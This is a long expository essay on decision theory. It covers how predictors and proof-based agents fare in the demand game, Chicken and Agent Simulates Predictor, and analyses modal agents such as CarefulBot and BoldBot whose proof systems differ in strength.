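Another reader compared the human's predictability to a binding commitment, since both persuade the opponent that the human will not give way. A critic objected that the human had not committed to anything and had merely made a move. The human was free to reconsider until the last moment, but a perfect predictor would have foreseen any change of mind, so the human had no need to rule one out. Schelling's conditions are that a commitment must be irrevocable and that the opponent must learn of it in time, and the agent's foresight serves the same purpose. Another comment pointed out that the human could achieve the same result by showing the agent the number and then leaving the room.

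Being predictable lets Row act as though it had moved first, but Row wins only if it goes straight. A driver who predictably swerves gets 1 against an opponent who notices.

A third argument is that the human is a good predictor too, and correctly expects the agent to write 1. If both players predict each other correctly, the difference in their predictive power cannot by itself explain why one gets nine times as much as the other. Gram_Stone replied that they predict in different ways, because the agent can work out everything the human will do, whereas the human reasons abstractly about how such an agent must behave.

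The method of prediction does not determine the winner. If the human could also run the agent's program on each possible demand, they would see that a demand of 9 gets a reply of 1, and would write 9 with even more confidence. If the agent inferred the human's demand of 9 from general knowledge of human psychology instead of a simulation, it would still write 1.

What each player knows, and how it uses that knowledge, matters more. The human knows how the agent's demand depends on the human's own, and uses this to choose the most profitable combination. The agent knows which number the human will write and treats it as fixed, so it can choose only between getting $1 and getting less.

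The driving game makes it possible to change these features separately:

| How Column chooses | What Row knows about Column | What happens | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees Row's action and makes the best reply | Knows how Column chooses | Row goes straight and Column swerves | 4, 1 |
| Foresees Row's action and makes the best reply | Knows nothing, and swerves half the time | Column does the opposite of Row | 2.5, 2.5 on average |
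| Has no foresight, but sees Row's final choice and makes the best reply | Knows how Column chooses | Row goes straight and Column swerves | 4, 1 |
| Foresees Row's action, but goes straight regardless | Knows how Column chooses | Row swerves and Column goes straight | 1, 4 |

Column loses because it takes Row's action as fixed and makes the best reply, and because Row knows that it will. Being able to predict Row does Column no harm if it goes straight whatever it predicts. Column would lose just as badly without predicting if it waited for Row's choice and then made the best reply.

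Once Row's action really is fixed, making the best reply to it cannot be harmful, and foresight is an advantage. One of the forum comments illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose the second player is certain to reject any offer below $9. A proposer who foresees this can offer $9 and keep $1, while one who doesn't may offer $5 and get nothing. But the second player has a reason to insist on $9 only if the proposer can foresee it, because otherwise insisting would usually lead to no deal.

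The agent in Slepnev's game is in a similar position. Given that the human will write 9, it can do no better than write 1, but the human writes 9 only because the agent will respond this way. The updateless agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe still writes 1, because it treats the result of its simulation as a fact that its own policy cannot change. An updateless agent might instead be expected to refuse, as it does with blackmail, and so remove the human's reason for writing 9.

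## Can an updateless agent refuse to be exploited by a human it can simulate?

The proof-based version of updateless decision theory accepts $1 when a human demands $9, even though an updateless agent seems to have the same reason to refuse this demand as it has to refuse blackmail. If humans knew that the agent would ruin any deal that left it with less than $5, a sensible human would write 5, and the agent would get $5 instead of $1. The proof-based agent gives in because of which facts it sets aside when it compares policies.

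### Observations and deductions

Soares and Fallenstein call the updateless method of choosing a rule before consulting the observation "policy selection". An agent that sees the virus released acts as if it couldn't tell whether the release is real or part of the researcher's prediction. Policy selection can't do worse than reacting to each observation as it comes, because that is also one of the available policies.

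Refusing works against the blackmailer because the blackmailer's prediction depends on the agent's source code. In Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent evaluates each possible output by its effects in every program that calls the agent's algorithm.

Unlike the blackmailer, the human in the demand game never runs the agent's program and has only heard that the agent predicts well. Another difference is that the agent deduces the number 9 from a simulation instead of observing it. An agent using policy selection disregards its observations when it chooses a policy, but policy selection doesn't specify whether it should also disregard what it has proved.

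### How the proof-based agent arrives at 1

The proof-based algorithm in Soares and Fallenstein's paper starts with descriptions of the agent's own program and of a program that computes the agent's payoff from everything in its environment. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, checking whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove a statement of the form "if the agent follows this policy, it gets this payoff". It adopts the first policy that has such a proof. Checking whether a proof exists would require a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, so the algorithm defines a good choice but doesn't offer a practical way to make one.

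The agent's payoff is 0 if the researcher does not blackmail it, −$100 million if it pays, and −$150 million if it refuses to pay after the virus is released. The algorithm first looks for a proof that some policy yields 0. It finds no such proof for paying, because a researcher who foresees payment will release the virus. The agent refuses because the algorithm can prove that refusing yields 0, given that the researcher's prediction and the agent's action come from the same program and must match.

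The same algorithm produces a very different result in the demand game:

1. The agent simulates the human. The simulation takes a finite number of steps, and a record of them amounts to a proof that the human writes 9.
2. From this, the agent proves what each of its own numbers would pay. Writing 0 pays nothing, writing 1 pays $1, and any number from 2 to 10 pays nothing because the total exceeds 10.
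3. The agent looks for a number that provably earns $10, then $9, and so on down. It finds none until it reaches $1, which it can earn by writing 1.
4. The agent writes 1.

If the axioms prove only truths, no proof, however clever, can show that writing 5 earns $5. If there were such a proof, the agent would write 5, or another number with a proven payoff at least as high. But the human has written 9, so the agent would get at most $1, and the axioms would have proved something false.

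The human chose 9 by reasoning about the agent, but the agent's proof uses only the result of that reasoning. The algorithm does not evaluate what the human would have written if the agent had been one that refuses.

Whether giving way is a mistake depends on where the human's belief comes from. Some humans would write 9 against any machine with a reputation for prediction, so the agent can get at most $1 against them and gains nothing by refusing. Other humans might have studied the agent closely enough to notice if it tended to refuse, and would then have written 5. It's unclear from the original story which kind of human the agent faces. The proof-based agent writes 1 in either case, as long as it can compute that the human writes 9.

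### Agent simulates predictor

A variant of Newcomb's problem, "Agent simulates predictor", shows that the weaker player's choice depends on how the agent thinks. Gary Drescher proposed it in April 2010, drawing on examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev published it in a 2011 forum post, *Example decision theory problem*.

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's program, the proof-based agent can prove that taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

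Drescher's predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent can fully simulate the predictor and deduce what is in the closed box. It then no longer regards the contents as depending on its choice, and taking the other box as well always adds $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have received the $1 million.

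Slepnev also gave a formal version. The agent examines every proof up to some length M, then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor examines proofs only up to a much smaller length, N, but it has an axiom that the agent lacks, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. This allows it to predict the agent as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to run the predictor, so it will prove that the closed box contains some definite amount, X.
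2. It will therefore prove that taking one box pays X and taking both pays X + $1,000.
3. If the agent nevertheless took one box, it must also have proved that doing so pays more than X + $1,000. Its proof system would then contradict itself.
4. The axiom rules out a contradiction, so the agent will take both boxes.

The predictor can reach this conclusion without knowing X. It then leaves the closed box empty, which makes X zero.

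One commenter objected that the problem assumes the predictor foresees the agent's choice, but also that the predictor would behave the same whatever the agent chose. These assumptions are compatible. The prediction is correct, and the agent treats it as fixed because the agent has already computed what the prediction is.

Other commenters objected to the extra axiom as an unfair "epistemic advantage". Without it, a consistent predictor could not find a proof of what the agent will do, and one commenter complained that the problem doesn't specify what happens in that case. If the predictor leaves the box empty by default, the agent still gets only $1,000. If it fills the box by default, the agent can work this out, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

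The limits on proof length are less important, because *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* shows the same failure in systems that can consult a halting oracle.

The demand game has the same structure:

| | Demand game | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What the weaker player expects | The agent will work out the number and make the best reply | The agent will work out the prediction and take both boxes |
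| What the weaker player does | Writes 9 | Leaves the closed box empty |
| What the agent proves | The human has written 9, whatever the agent writes | The closed box is empty, whatever the agent takes |
| What the agent gets | $1 | $1,000 |
| What it could get if the weaker player expected otherwise | $5 | $1,000,000 |

Chicken follows the same pattern when Row goes straight because it expects Column to foresee this and swerve. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no interest in the money. The agent forgoes $999,000 even though nobody is trying to exploit it.

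A participant in the forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* believed that Drescher had distilled the problem from the demand game. The participant claimed to be the first to present that game as a difficulty for updateless decision theory, and couldn't find it in the Slepnev work that Soares and Fallenstein cite.

### Choosing a policy before running the simulation

An agent could avoid the trap by settling on a policy before it learns what the other player will do. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) works out a version of this idea using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works rather like a market in which traders bet on what will turn out to be true.

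The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it acts on the improved probabilities. If the full run has *n* stages, the agent chooses its policy at an earlier stage, *f*(*n*), which might be the logarithm of *n*. With a million stages, that would be around stage 14.

In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor stops at some stage before *n*, so the agent can eventually work out the prediction. But if *f*(*n*) is early enough, the predictor has time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. At that point, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction but can see that a policy of taking one box leads to a full box, so it does best to commit to taking one box.

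The agent may still exploit any slack in the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take one box, the agent does best to take one box just over 95 per cent of the time. Taking both boxes the rest of the time adds about $50 to its average payoff of $1 million. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent takes one box every time.

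In the demand game, the agent would have to choose whether to refuse or give way before working out the human's number. Suppose it assigns probability *r* to the human anticipating a refusal and writing 5, and otherwise expects the human to write 9. Refusing any demand above 5 then earns 5*r* dollars on average. Always making the best reply earns $1 from a human who expects it, so refusing is better if *r* is greater than 1/5. Early policy selection can therefore produce a refusal, but only if the agent's rough first estimate of the human is good enough.

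Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose *f*. The agent must wait until its beliefs are sensible, but must choose its policy before it learns the fact that would tempt it to give way. A slower-growing *f* protects the agent from more facts, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. When a commenter suggested that the agent could look for such problems at the start, Demski replied that its initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise them.

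Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto responded that each extra stage adds protection but also gives more influence to a version of the agent that knows very little. He thought the general problem was unsolvable, because an agent can't tell which facts it should ignore unless it has already thought about them or happened to start with the right beliefs. Choosing early can also lead to rash commitments, especially if the opponent does the same.

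### Ignoring a proof, or stopping before finding it

Another possible repair is to let the agent prove that the human writes 9 and then disregard the proof. A commenter on Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N would leave it with only $1,000. The algorithm as written couldn't use this result, because it takes the action with the highest proven payoff and has no rule for rejecting proofs that would be harmful to use.

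Such a rule would be hard to write even for the demand game. Without any information about the human's number, the agent can't prove what any demand above zero would earn. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev's agent breaks down if it cannot find a payoff for each action. To choose well, the agent would need to replace the discarded fact with a proof of how the human's number depends on the agent's policy.

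The agent also shouldn't ignore the human's number altogether. If the human writes 3, the agent can safely take $7, but only if it knows the number. It would do better to use the prediction when the demand is small and refuse when the demand is large. Demski similarly doubted that facts in general divide neatly into those an agent should use and those it should ignore. He preferred to ask how the agent's action should depend on each fact, which is again a question of choosing a policy.

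Limiting the length of proofs looks simpler. In Drescher's problem, the agent could consider only proofs too short to contain a full simulation of the predictor. It would not learn what was in the box, but it might still find a short, general argument that the predictor will correctly anticipate its choice. If it did, it would take one box and get the million. The limit must allow the general argument but rule out the simulation, so the right limit depends on the predictor.

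Limiting proof length is a less promising repair against the human. It helps only if every proof of the opponent's action is long, which is unlikely when the opponent has reasoned in a simple and predictable way. Simulating a human brain would take an enormous number of steps, but the agent can instead reason that the human expects the agent to make the best reply and therefore writes 9. An agent that accepts this short argument will write 1 without any simulation.

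### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well in every imaginable problem. For example, a predictor could punish every agent except those that choose the first option in alphabetical order. Losing in such a problem is weak evidence that an agent reasons badly. The forum question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* asked whether Drescher's problem is unfair in the same way.

Many people regard the ordinary Newcomb problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent ends up choosing. In Drescher's problem, how the agent reaches its choice also matters, because the predictor can follow brief, general reasoning but may be unable to follow a vast calculation. Two agents that would both take one box could therefore receive different amounts. A commenter on Slepnev's original post made the stricter objection that the problem is ill-posed, because in the commenter's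 framework a predictor may examine an agent's strategy but not the decision theory that produced it.

One of the answers described three basically equivalent classes of problem that are fair for updateless agents: single-player games with a sequence of moves, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas in a logic of provability. Drescher's problem doesn't fit any of them, because it involves ordinary programs with limited computing power. The person who proposed these classes agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit, but left open whether someone could define a better class that includes it.

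According to another answer, the problem becomes fair when it is repeated. Suppose the predictor is a logical inductor that knows what happened in all earlier rounds. If the agent consistently takes one box, the predictor will eventually learn to expect this whatever the agent's source code looks like, so only the agent's policy will matter.

Repetition would help in the demand game too, provided the human learns from experience. An agent that gives way twice gets $2. If it refuses the first demand for $9 and the human then writes 5, it gets nothing in the first round and $5 in the second, so a single later round is enough to make up for the refusal. But this doesn't solve the original problem, in which the players meet once and the human has no earlier behaviour to learn from.

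A third participant said that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and thought that Drescher's problem does this for bargaining. This sense of "fair" differs from the technical one but is more relevant to Chicken, because drivers and negotiators often base their choices on how they expect an opponent to think. The technical definition helps to decide which problems a general theory should be able to solve, but an agent can't avoid losing to these opponents by pointing out that they responded to its reasoning as well as its actions.

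### How much refusal would deter the human?

Suppose that the machine refuses a demand for $9 with probability *x*, leaving both players with nothing, and that writing 5 is sure to earn the human $5. The human's expected payoffs are:

- Writing 9: 9(1 − *x*)
- Writing 5: 5

Writing 9 pays more than writing 5 only if *x* is below 4/9 (about 44 per cent). The machine therefore doesn't need to refuse every time. If the human thinks the machine is as likely to refuse as to give way, writing 9 is worth only $4.50 on average, so the human does better to write 5.

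The machine can refuse smaller demands less often. To make a larger demand no better for the human than asking for 5, it must refuse 6 one time in six, 7 two times in seven and 8 three times in eight. If it refuses slightly more often than this, the human has a reason to ask for 5, and the machine still accepts many of the larger demands.

Partial refusal also costs the machine less against people who won't be deterred. Suppose a fraction *s* of humans write 9 whatever the machine does, and the rest write 5 if the machine refuses often enough. Always refusing 9 earns the machine an average of 5(1 − *s*). If *s* is below 80 per cent, this beats the $1 it would get by always giving way. Refusing just over 4/9 of the time earns about 5(1 − *s*) + 5*s*/9, which beats $1 if *s* is below 90 per cent.

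In Chicken with the standard payoffs, a predictor could promise to swerve if it foresees that Row will swerve, and to go straight with probability *x* if it foresees that Row will go straight. Row then gets 3 from swerving and expects 4(1 − *x*) from going straight, so Row swerves if *x* is above 1/4, and both players get 3. If the predictor instead goes straight when it foresees that Row will swerve, Row gets only 1 from swerving, and *x* must exceed 3/4 to deter Row from going straight.

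These thresholds apply to the weaker player's beliefs, so a secret intention to refuse does not deter that player. The proof-based agent, by contrast, never refuses once it has proved that the human writes 9, so a human who understands it well will correctly set *x* to zero.

### A machine that always demands 9

The machine can reverse the positions if humans know that it will demand 9 no matter what it predicts. A human who makes the best reply will then write 1, because any higher number earns nothing. The machine gets $9 and the human gets $1.

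The human must be very confident that the machine will demand 9 before yielding this much. Suppose there is a probability *y* that the machine demands 9 whatever the human writes, and that otherwise it makes the best reply to the human's number. The human can get $1 for certain by writing 1, or 9(1 − *y*) on average by writing 9, so writing 1 is better only if *y* is above 8/9. The machine therefore has to be twice as convincing to get most of the money as it does to deter demands above $5, for which a probability of 4/9 is enough.

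If the machine can prove that the human will examine its policy and make the best reply, it can also prove that always demanding 9 earns more than insisting on an even split of 5. An updateless agent would then choose the policy of always demanding 9. The same decision theory can therefore earn the machine $9 against a human who responds to its actual policy, but only $1 against one who acts on its general reputation. But if the human has already written 9, or would rather take nothing than accept $1, a machine that always demands 9 gets nothing.

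## Does the player with the stronger proof system win?

The human who writes 9 and the machine that simulates the human differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of greater ability. Programs allow a cleaner comparison, because two programs can follow the same rule, read each other's source code, and differ only in how much they can prove about each other. In Chicken, the program that can prove more wins under one simple rule and loses under another that looks almost the same.

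### A tower of proof systems

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any string of symbols, including a program's source code, as a number, so PA can also prove statements about programs. If a program stops and gives a certain output, PA can prove that it does from a record of the run. Proving that a search will never succeed is much harder.

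A proof system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that some statement is unprovable in PA also shows that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this about any statement unless PA is inconsistent.

Mathematicians can add the missing statement as an axiom. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues build a sequence of systems this way in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. PA+0 is PA itself, PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each system proves everything the earlier ones prove, and more.

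The extra strength helps a player prove that a weaker system has no proof of a statement. For example, if a program always goes straight, PA can easily prove that it does. But PA can't prove the statement "PA does not prove that this program swerves", because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the program swerves, and PA can't prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove the statement, since it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the same example with a program that always defects, and calls the distinction essential. It matters in Chicken because a program's action may depend on its failure to find a proof, and an opponent may need a stronger system to predict that action.

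### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves X, then X" only for statements X that it can prove anyway.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Since no contradiction is true, "if PA proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the contradiction.

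Löb's theorem also makes some circular arguments valid. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both cooperate, even though each seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate. FairBot's source code makes it easy to prove in PA that if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then it does. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates, and both copies find this proof.

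Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members a similar question about a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a certain length. The program cooperates if its length limit is large enough, but after five minutes of discussion, about 95 per cent of the group predicted that the search would fail and the program would defect.

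### CarefulBot and BoldBot

Barasz and colleagues left open how such programs would fare in more complicated games, especially those with several equilibria. The forum post *Modal Chicken* examines how they play Chicken. Its players are modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents. They are named after modal logic, one version of which deals with provability.

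In the post, SwerveBot always swerves and NerveBot always goes straight, whatever the opponent does. CarefulBot swerves if it proves that the opponent goes straight, and otherwise goes straight.

The post's goal is to find agents that always swerve against themselves and swerve only against opponents that go straight. No agent can do both, because an agent that swerves against its own copy is swerving against an opponent that also swerves. According to the post's Theorem 1.1, CarefulBot nevertheless swerves against itself.

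A commenter pointed out that the theorem is false. If CarefulBot swerved against its copy, it would have proved in PA that the copy goes straight. But the copy would swerve too, so PA would have proved something false. The commenter traced the mistake to a step that assumes a fact about what CarefulBot does must also be provable.

The same commenter thought that CarefulBot did not deserve its name, since it goes straight whenever it is in doubt. Another proposed calling it something like BoldBot and giving the name CarefulBot to an agent that swerves in doubt. With these names, the two agents are:

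- **CarefulBot** goes straight if it proves that the opponent swerves. Otherwise, it swerves.
- **BoldBot** swerves if it proves that the opponent goes straight. Otherwise, it goes straight.

Both make the best response to anything they prove, so both go straight against SwerveBot and swerve against NerveBot. They differ only in their default action when they find no proof. CarefulBot's default is the cautious action.

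One reader wanted an agent that swerves exactly when its opponent does not, with no mention of proofs in its definition. The commenter who had found the error replied that no modal agent can do this. The rule also leads to a contradiction when the agent plays its own copy, because the two make the same move but the rule requires them to make opposite moves. CarefulBot and BoldBot avoid this problem because they respond to proofs about the opponent's action rather than to the action itself.

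### Numbered worlds

There is a simple way to work out what such agents do without writing any proofs. Imagine a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each world sees all the worlds with lower numbers. Each agent has an action in every world, which depends on what counts as provable there:

- "PA proves X" holds in world *k* if X holds in every world from 0 to *k* − 1.
- "PA+*n* proves X" holds in world *k* if X holds in every world from *n* to *k* − 1.

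If there are no worlds in the range, the statement holds automatically. In world 0, every system therefore proves everything, including contradictions. In world 1, PA is consistent, but PA+1 and all the systems above it still prove everything. In general, PA+*n* is consistent only in worlds above *n*. The low worlds are imaginary cases in which some of the systems are inconsistent. If every system in the tower is consistent, an agent's real action is the one it settles on as the world number rises.

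Modal agents always settle on an action. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains that "PA proves X" can change from true to false as the world number rises, but never back. Once X fails in some world, "PA proves X" is false in every higher world. An agent's action depends on a limited number of such statements, so it can change only a limited number of times.

Logicians call this picture a Kripke model. A comment on the forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the worlds to successive days of a discussion. Agents decide what to do based on earlier days, and on the first day everything counts as true.

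Löb's theorem is easy to see in this picture. Suppose that X holds in a world whenever it holds in all the worlds below. World 0 has no worlds below it, so X holds there. It must then hold in world 1, then in world 2, and so on.

### Equally strong agents

Suppose first that two BoldBots both use PA. In world 0, each automatically has a proof that the other goes straight, so both swerve. In world 1, neither has such a proof, because both swerved in world 0, so both default to going straight. The same happens in every higher world, because they all see world 0. The two BoldBots therefore crash, and each gets 0. A commenter reached the same answer by symmetry. Identical BoldBots must prove the same things, and if both proved that the other goes straight, both would swerve and both proofs would be false.

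When two CarefulBots play each other, each automatically has a proof in world 0 that the other swerves, so both go straight. Because both went straight in world 0, neither has such a proof in world 1 or any higher world, so both swerve in those worlds and each gets 3.

If CarefulBot meets BoldBot, CarefulBot goes straight in world 0 and BoldBot swerves. In world 1, CarefulBot goes straight again because BoldBot swerved in world 0, and BoldBot swerves again because CarefulBot went straight. The same happens in every higher world, so CarefulBot, the more cautious agent, wins with a payoff of 4 to BoldBot's 1.

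The proof behind this result is circular in the same way as FairBot's. CarefulBot looks for a proof that BoldBot swerves, and BoldBot looks for a proof that CarefulBot goes straight. If PA proves both statements, the agents act on the proofs and make the statements true, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove them.

*Modal Chicken* proposes a more elaborate agent, AstuteBot, which was meant to exploit the agent now called BoldBot, swerve against itself and NerveBot, and go straight against SwerveBot. AstuteBot's definition combines three proof systems, and a commenter couldn't tell what it was supposed to do. The renamed CarefulBot achieves all four results using only PA.

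### Unequally strong agents

One of the commenters suggested giving the agents different levels of the tower. Suppose that one CarefulBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA. The worlds then look like this:

| World | CarefulBot with PA+1 | CarefulBot with PA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes straight | Goes straight |
| 1 | Goes straight | Swerves |
| 2 | Goes straight | Swerves |
| 3 and above | Goes straight | Swerves |

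In world 1, the weaker agent sees that the stronger one went straight in world 0, so it has no proof that the stronger agent swerves. It therefore swerves in this world and all higher ones. The stronger agent still proves everything in world 1, so it goes straight. From world 2 onwards, the stronger agent considers only what happened in world 1 and above, where the weaker agent always swerved. It therefore has a proof that the weaker agent swerves, so it keeps going straight. The stronger CarefulBot gets 4 and the weaker one gets 1.

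The result is reversed if both agents are BoldBots:

| World | BoldBot with PA+1 | BoldBot with PA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swerves | Swerves |
| 1 | Swerves | Goes straight |
| 2 | Swerves | Goes straight |
| 3 and above | Swerves | Goes straight |

The weaker BoldBot sees that the stronger one swerved in world 0, so in every later world it has no proof that the stronger one goes straight, and it goes straight by default. The stronger BoldBot proves that the weaker one goes straight, so it swerves. As a result of its better proof system, the stronger BoldBot gets 1 and the weaker one gets 4.

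Any other two levels of the tower give the same results, however far apart they are. Suppose the weaker agent uses PA+*m* and the stronger one uses PA+*n*. Up to world *m*, both agents act as if they had a proof. From world *m* + 1 on, the weaker agent has no proof and follows its default. The stronger agent ignores all worlds below *n*, so it considers only worlds where the weaker agent follows its default, and it makes the best response to that default.

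The commenter claimed that the stronger proof system wins between CarefulBots, but the argument had gaps. The commenter started by assuming that the stronger agent goes straight, which was the conclusion the argument needed to prove. The commenter also described the stronger system as having an axiom that everything the weaker system proves is true, but the axiom is only that the weaker system is consistent, which is a weaker claim.

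A sound version of the argument uses Gödel's theorem. The weaker agent, the CarefulBot with PA, goes straight only if PA proves that its opponent swerves. The opponent swerves only if PA+1 fails to prove something, so a proof that it swerves would also show that PA+1 is consistent. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent. The weaker agent therefore finds no proof and swerves. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom and can prove all of this, so the stronger agent proves that the weaker one swerves.

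Two equally strong CarefulBots can't exploit each other in this way. Each would have to show that the other's search for a proof fails, which would require an axiom that their shared system is consistent. Neither has that axiom, so both swerve.

### Swapping the two actions

The commenter had trouble working out what unequal BoldBots do, but then noticed that swapping "swerve" and "go straight" throughout CarefulBot's rule gives BoldBot's rule. So if the stronger CarefulBot goes straight, the stronger BoldBot should swerve. The commenter was no longer sure that the proof about CarefulBots was valid, but the worlds confirm both results.

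Critch and colleagues had considered a similar shortcut for agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but warned that it isn't quite valid, because swapping the actions in two programs doesn't swap them inside the procedure that checks their proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solve this problem by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike, so any proof remains a proof of the same length after the swap. They show that swapping the actions in both programs then always swaps the outcome, and they checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

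Duclaux and colleagues work with the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their result also applies to Chicken because their programs don't refer to the payoffs. The result also implies that a program and its swapped version always take opposite actions against each other, so CarefulBot and BoldBot can't crash if they have the same limit on proof length. Showing that BoldBot is the one that swerves requires Löb's theorem, since symmetry alone doesn't determine which of them does.

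### Why the default decides

In every match between two agents of the same kind but different strength, the weaker agent's default determines which of them wins. The weaker agent finds no proof and follows its default. The stronger one proves that this will happen and makes the best response, which is to go straight and get 4 if the default is to swerve, or to swerve and get 1 if the default is to go straight.

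The stronger BoldBot is in much the same position as the predictor that loses to a driver who predictably goes straight. Its extra strength helps it, because it would get 0 against an equally strong opponent. But it helps the weaker BoldBot more, whose payoff rises from 0 to 4.

In some games, greater strength always helps. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. For any finite group of modal agents, the post constructs a more complex agent that beats them all. In each world, this agent makes the winning reply to what its opponent did in the world below. Since the opponent's action eventually settles, the agent eventually wins. In matching pennies, the best response to any action wins, but in Chicken the best response to an opponent that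 goes straight is to swerve.

For some pairs of agents, it also makes no difference who has the stronger proof system. Barasz and colleagues found that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. CarefulBot also beats BoldBot whichever of them has the stronger system. In world 0, CarefulBot goes straight and BoldBot swerves, so each has the proof it needs in every later world, whatever range of worlds it considers. In both cases, the agents look for proofs of the same outcome, so each one's proof supports the other's.

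When two CarefulBots play each other, each looks for a proof that the other will swerve, so that it can go straight. These outcomes are incompatible, so at most one agent can be right. The agent with the stronger proof system can find a proof that the other can't.

Two CarefulBots of equal strength get 3 each. If players could choose the level of their agent's proof system, one could move up a level and get 4, leaving the other with 1. The other could then move up two levels and reverse the result. There is no highest level, so no pair of levels is stable as long as both players stick to CarefulBot.

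With BoldBot, each player would rather have the weaker proof system. If both choose PA, they crash and get 0. If only one moves up to PA+1, that player gets 1 and the opponent gets 4. If both move up, they crash again. Each player therefore wants the other to move up, so choosing a proof system becomes another contest over who will give way.

### Limits on proof length

Modal agents are highly idealised. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes them as having access to a halting oracle, so they never run out of time searching for a proof. A later comment on that page describes contests between modal agents as a way to illustrate a few basic ideas in decision theory, and no longer as an essential line of research.

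Real programs have to stop searching for proofs at some point, and this can change who wins. Critch and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads only proofs of up to ten characters. It can't prove that a program which always defects will defect, although this is obvious from the code. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for that proof.

If CarefulBot and BoldBot both had a limit of ten characters, neither would find a proof. CarefulBot would swerve and BoldBot would go straight, so BoldBot would win. With large enough limits, CarefulBot wins again. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch and colleagues use for other pairs of agents. If there were a short enough proof that CarefulBot goes straight and BoldBot swerves, each agent could derive what it needs from that proof in a few extra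 lines, and both would then act that way. The theorem guarantees that such a proof exists once the limits are large enough.

A longer proof search doesn't guarantee that CarefulBot wins. If BoldBot can only search proofs of up to ten characters, it finds no proof and goes straight, however long CarefulBot can search. Since BoldBot doesn't swerve, CarefulBot can't prove that it does, so CarefulBot swerves and gets 1. In a match between different kinds of agent, BoldBot can therefore win because its search is too short to find the proof that would make it swerve.

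Between two CarefulBots, a much longer search might give the same advantage as a stronger set of axioms. Duclaux and colleagues note that when a search of limited length fails, the same proof system can prove that it failed, but the proof may be longer than the original limit. A CarefulBot with a far larger limit could check every proof within its opponent's limit. If none of them shows that the CarefulBot with the larger limit swerves, that bot can prove that its opponent will swerve, and go straight. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with the opponent's limit.

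### An agent that proves nothing

NerveBot doesn't look for proofs, yet it beats CarefulBot and BoldBot at every level of the tower. BoldBot proves that NerveBot goes straight, so it swerves. CarefulBot looks for a proof that NerveBot swerves, finds none and swerves by default. In both cases, NerveBot gets 4 and its opponent gets 1.

The results so far, with the first agent's payoff listed first, are:

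| Match | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally strong CarefulBots | Both swerve | 3, 3 |
| Stronger CarefulBot against weaker CarefulBot | The weaker one swerves | 4, 1 |
| Two equally strong BoldBots | They crash | 0, 0 |
| Stronger BoldBot against weaker BoldBot | The stronger one swerves | 1, 4 |
| CarefulBot against BoldBot, at any levels | BoldBot swerves | 4, 1 |
| NerveBot against CarefulBot or BoldBot | NerveBot's opponent swerves | 4, 1 |

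A player choosing a program to play against CarefulBot therefore doesn't need a stronger proof system. NerveBot gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, against a CarefulBot of any strength. Two equally strong CarefulBots avoid a crash and get 3 each, but this is not an equilibrium, because either player could do better by submitting NerveBot.

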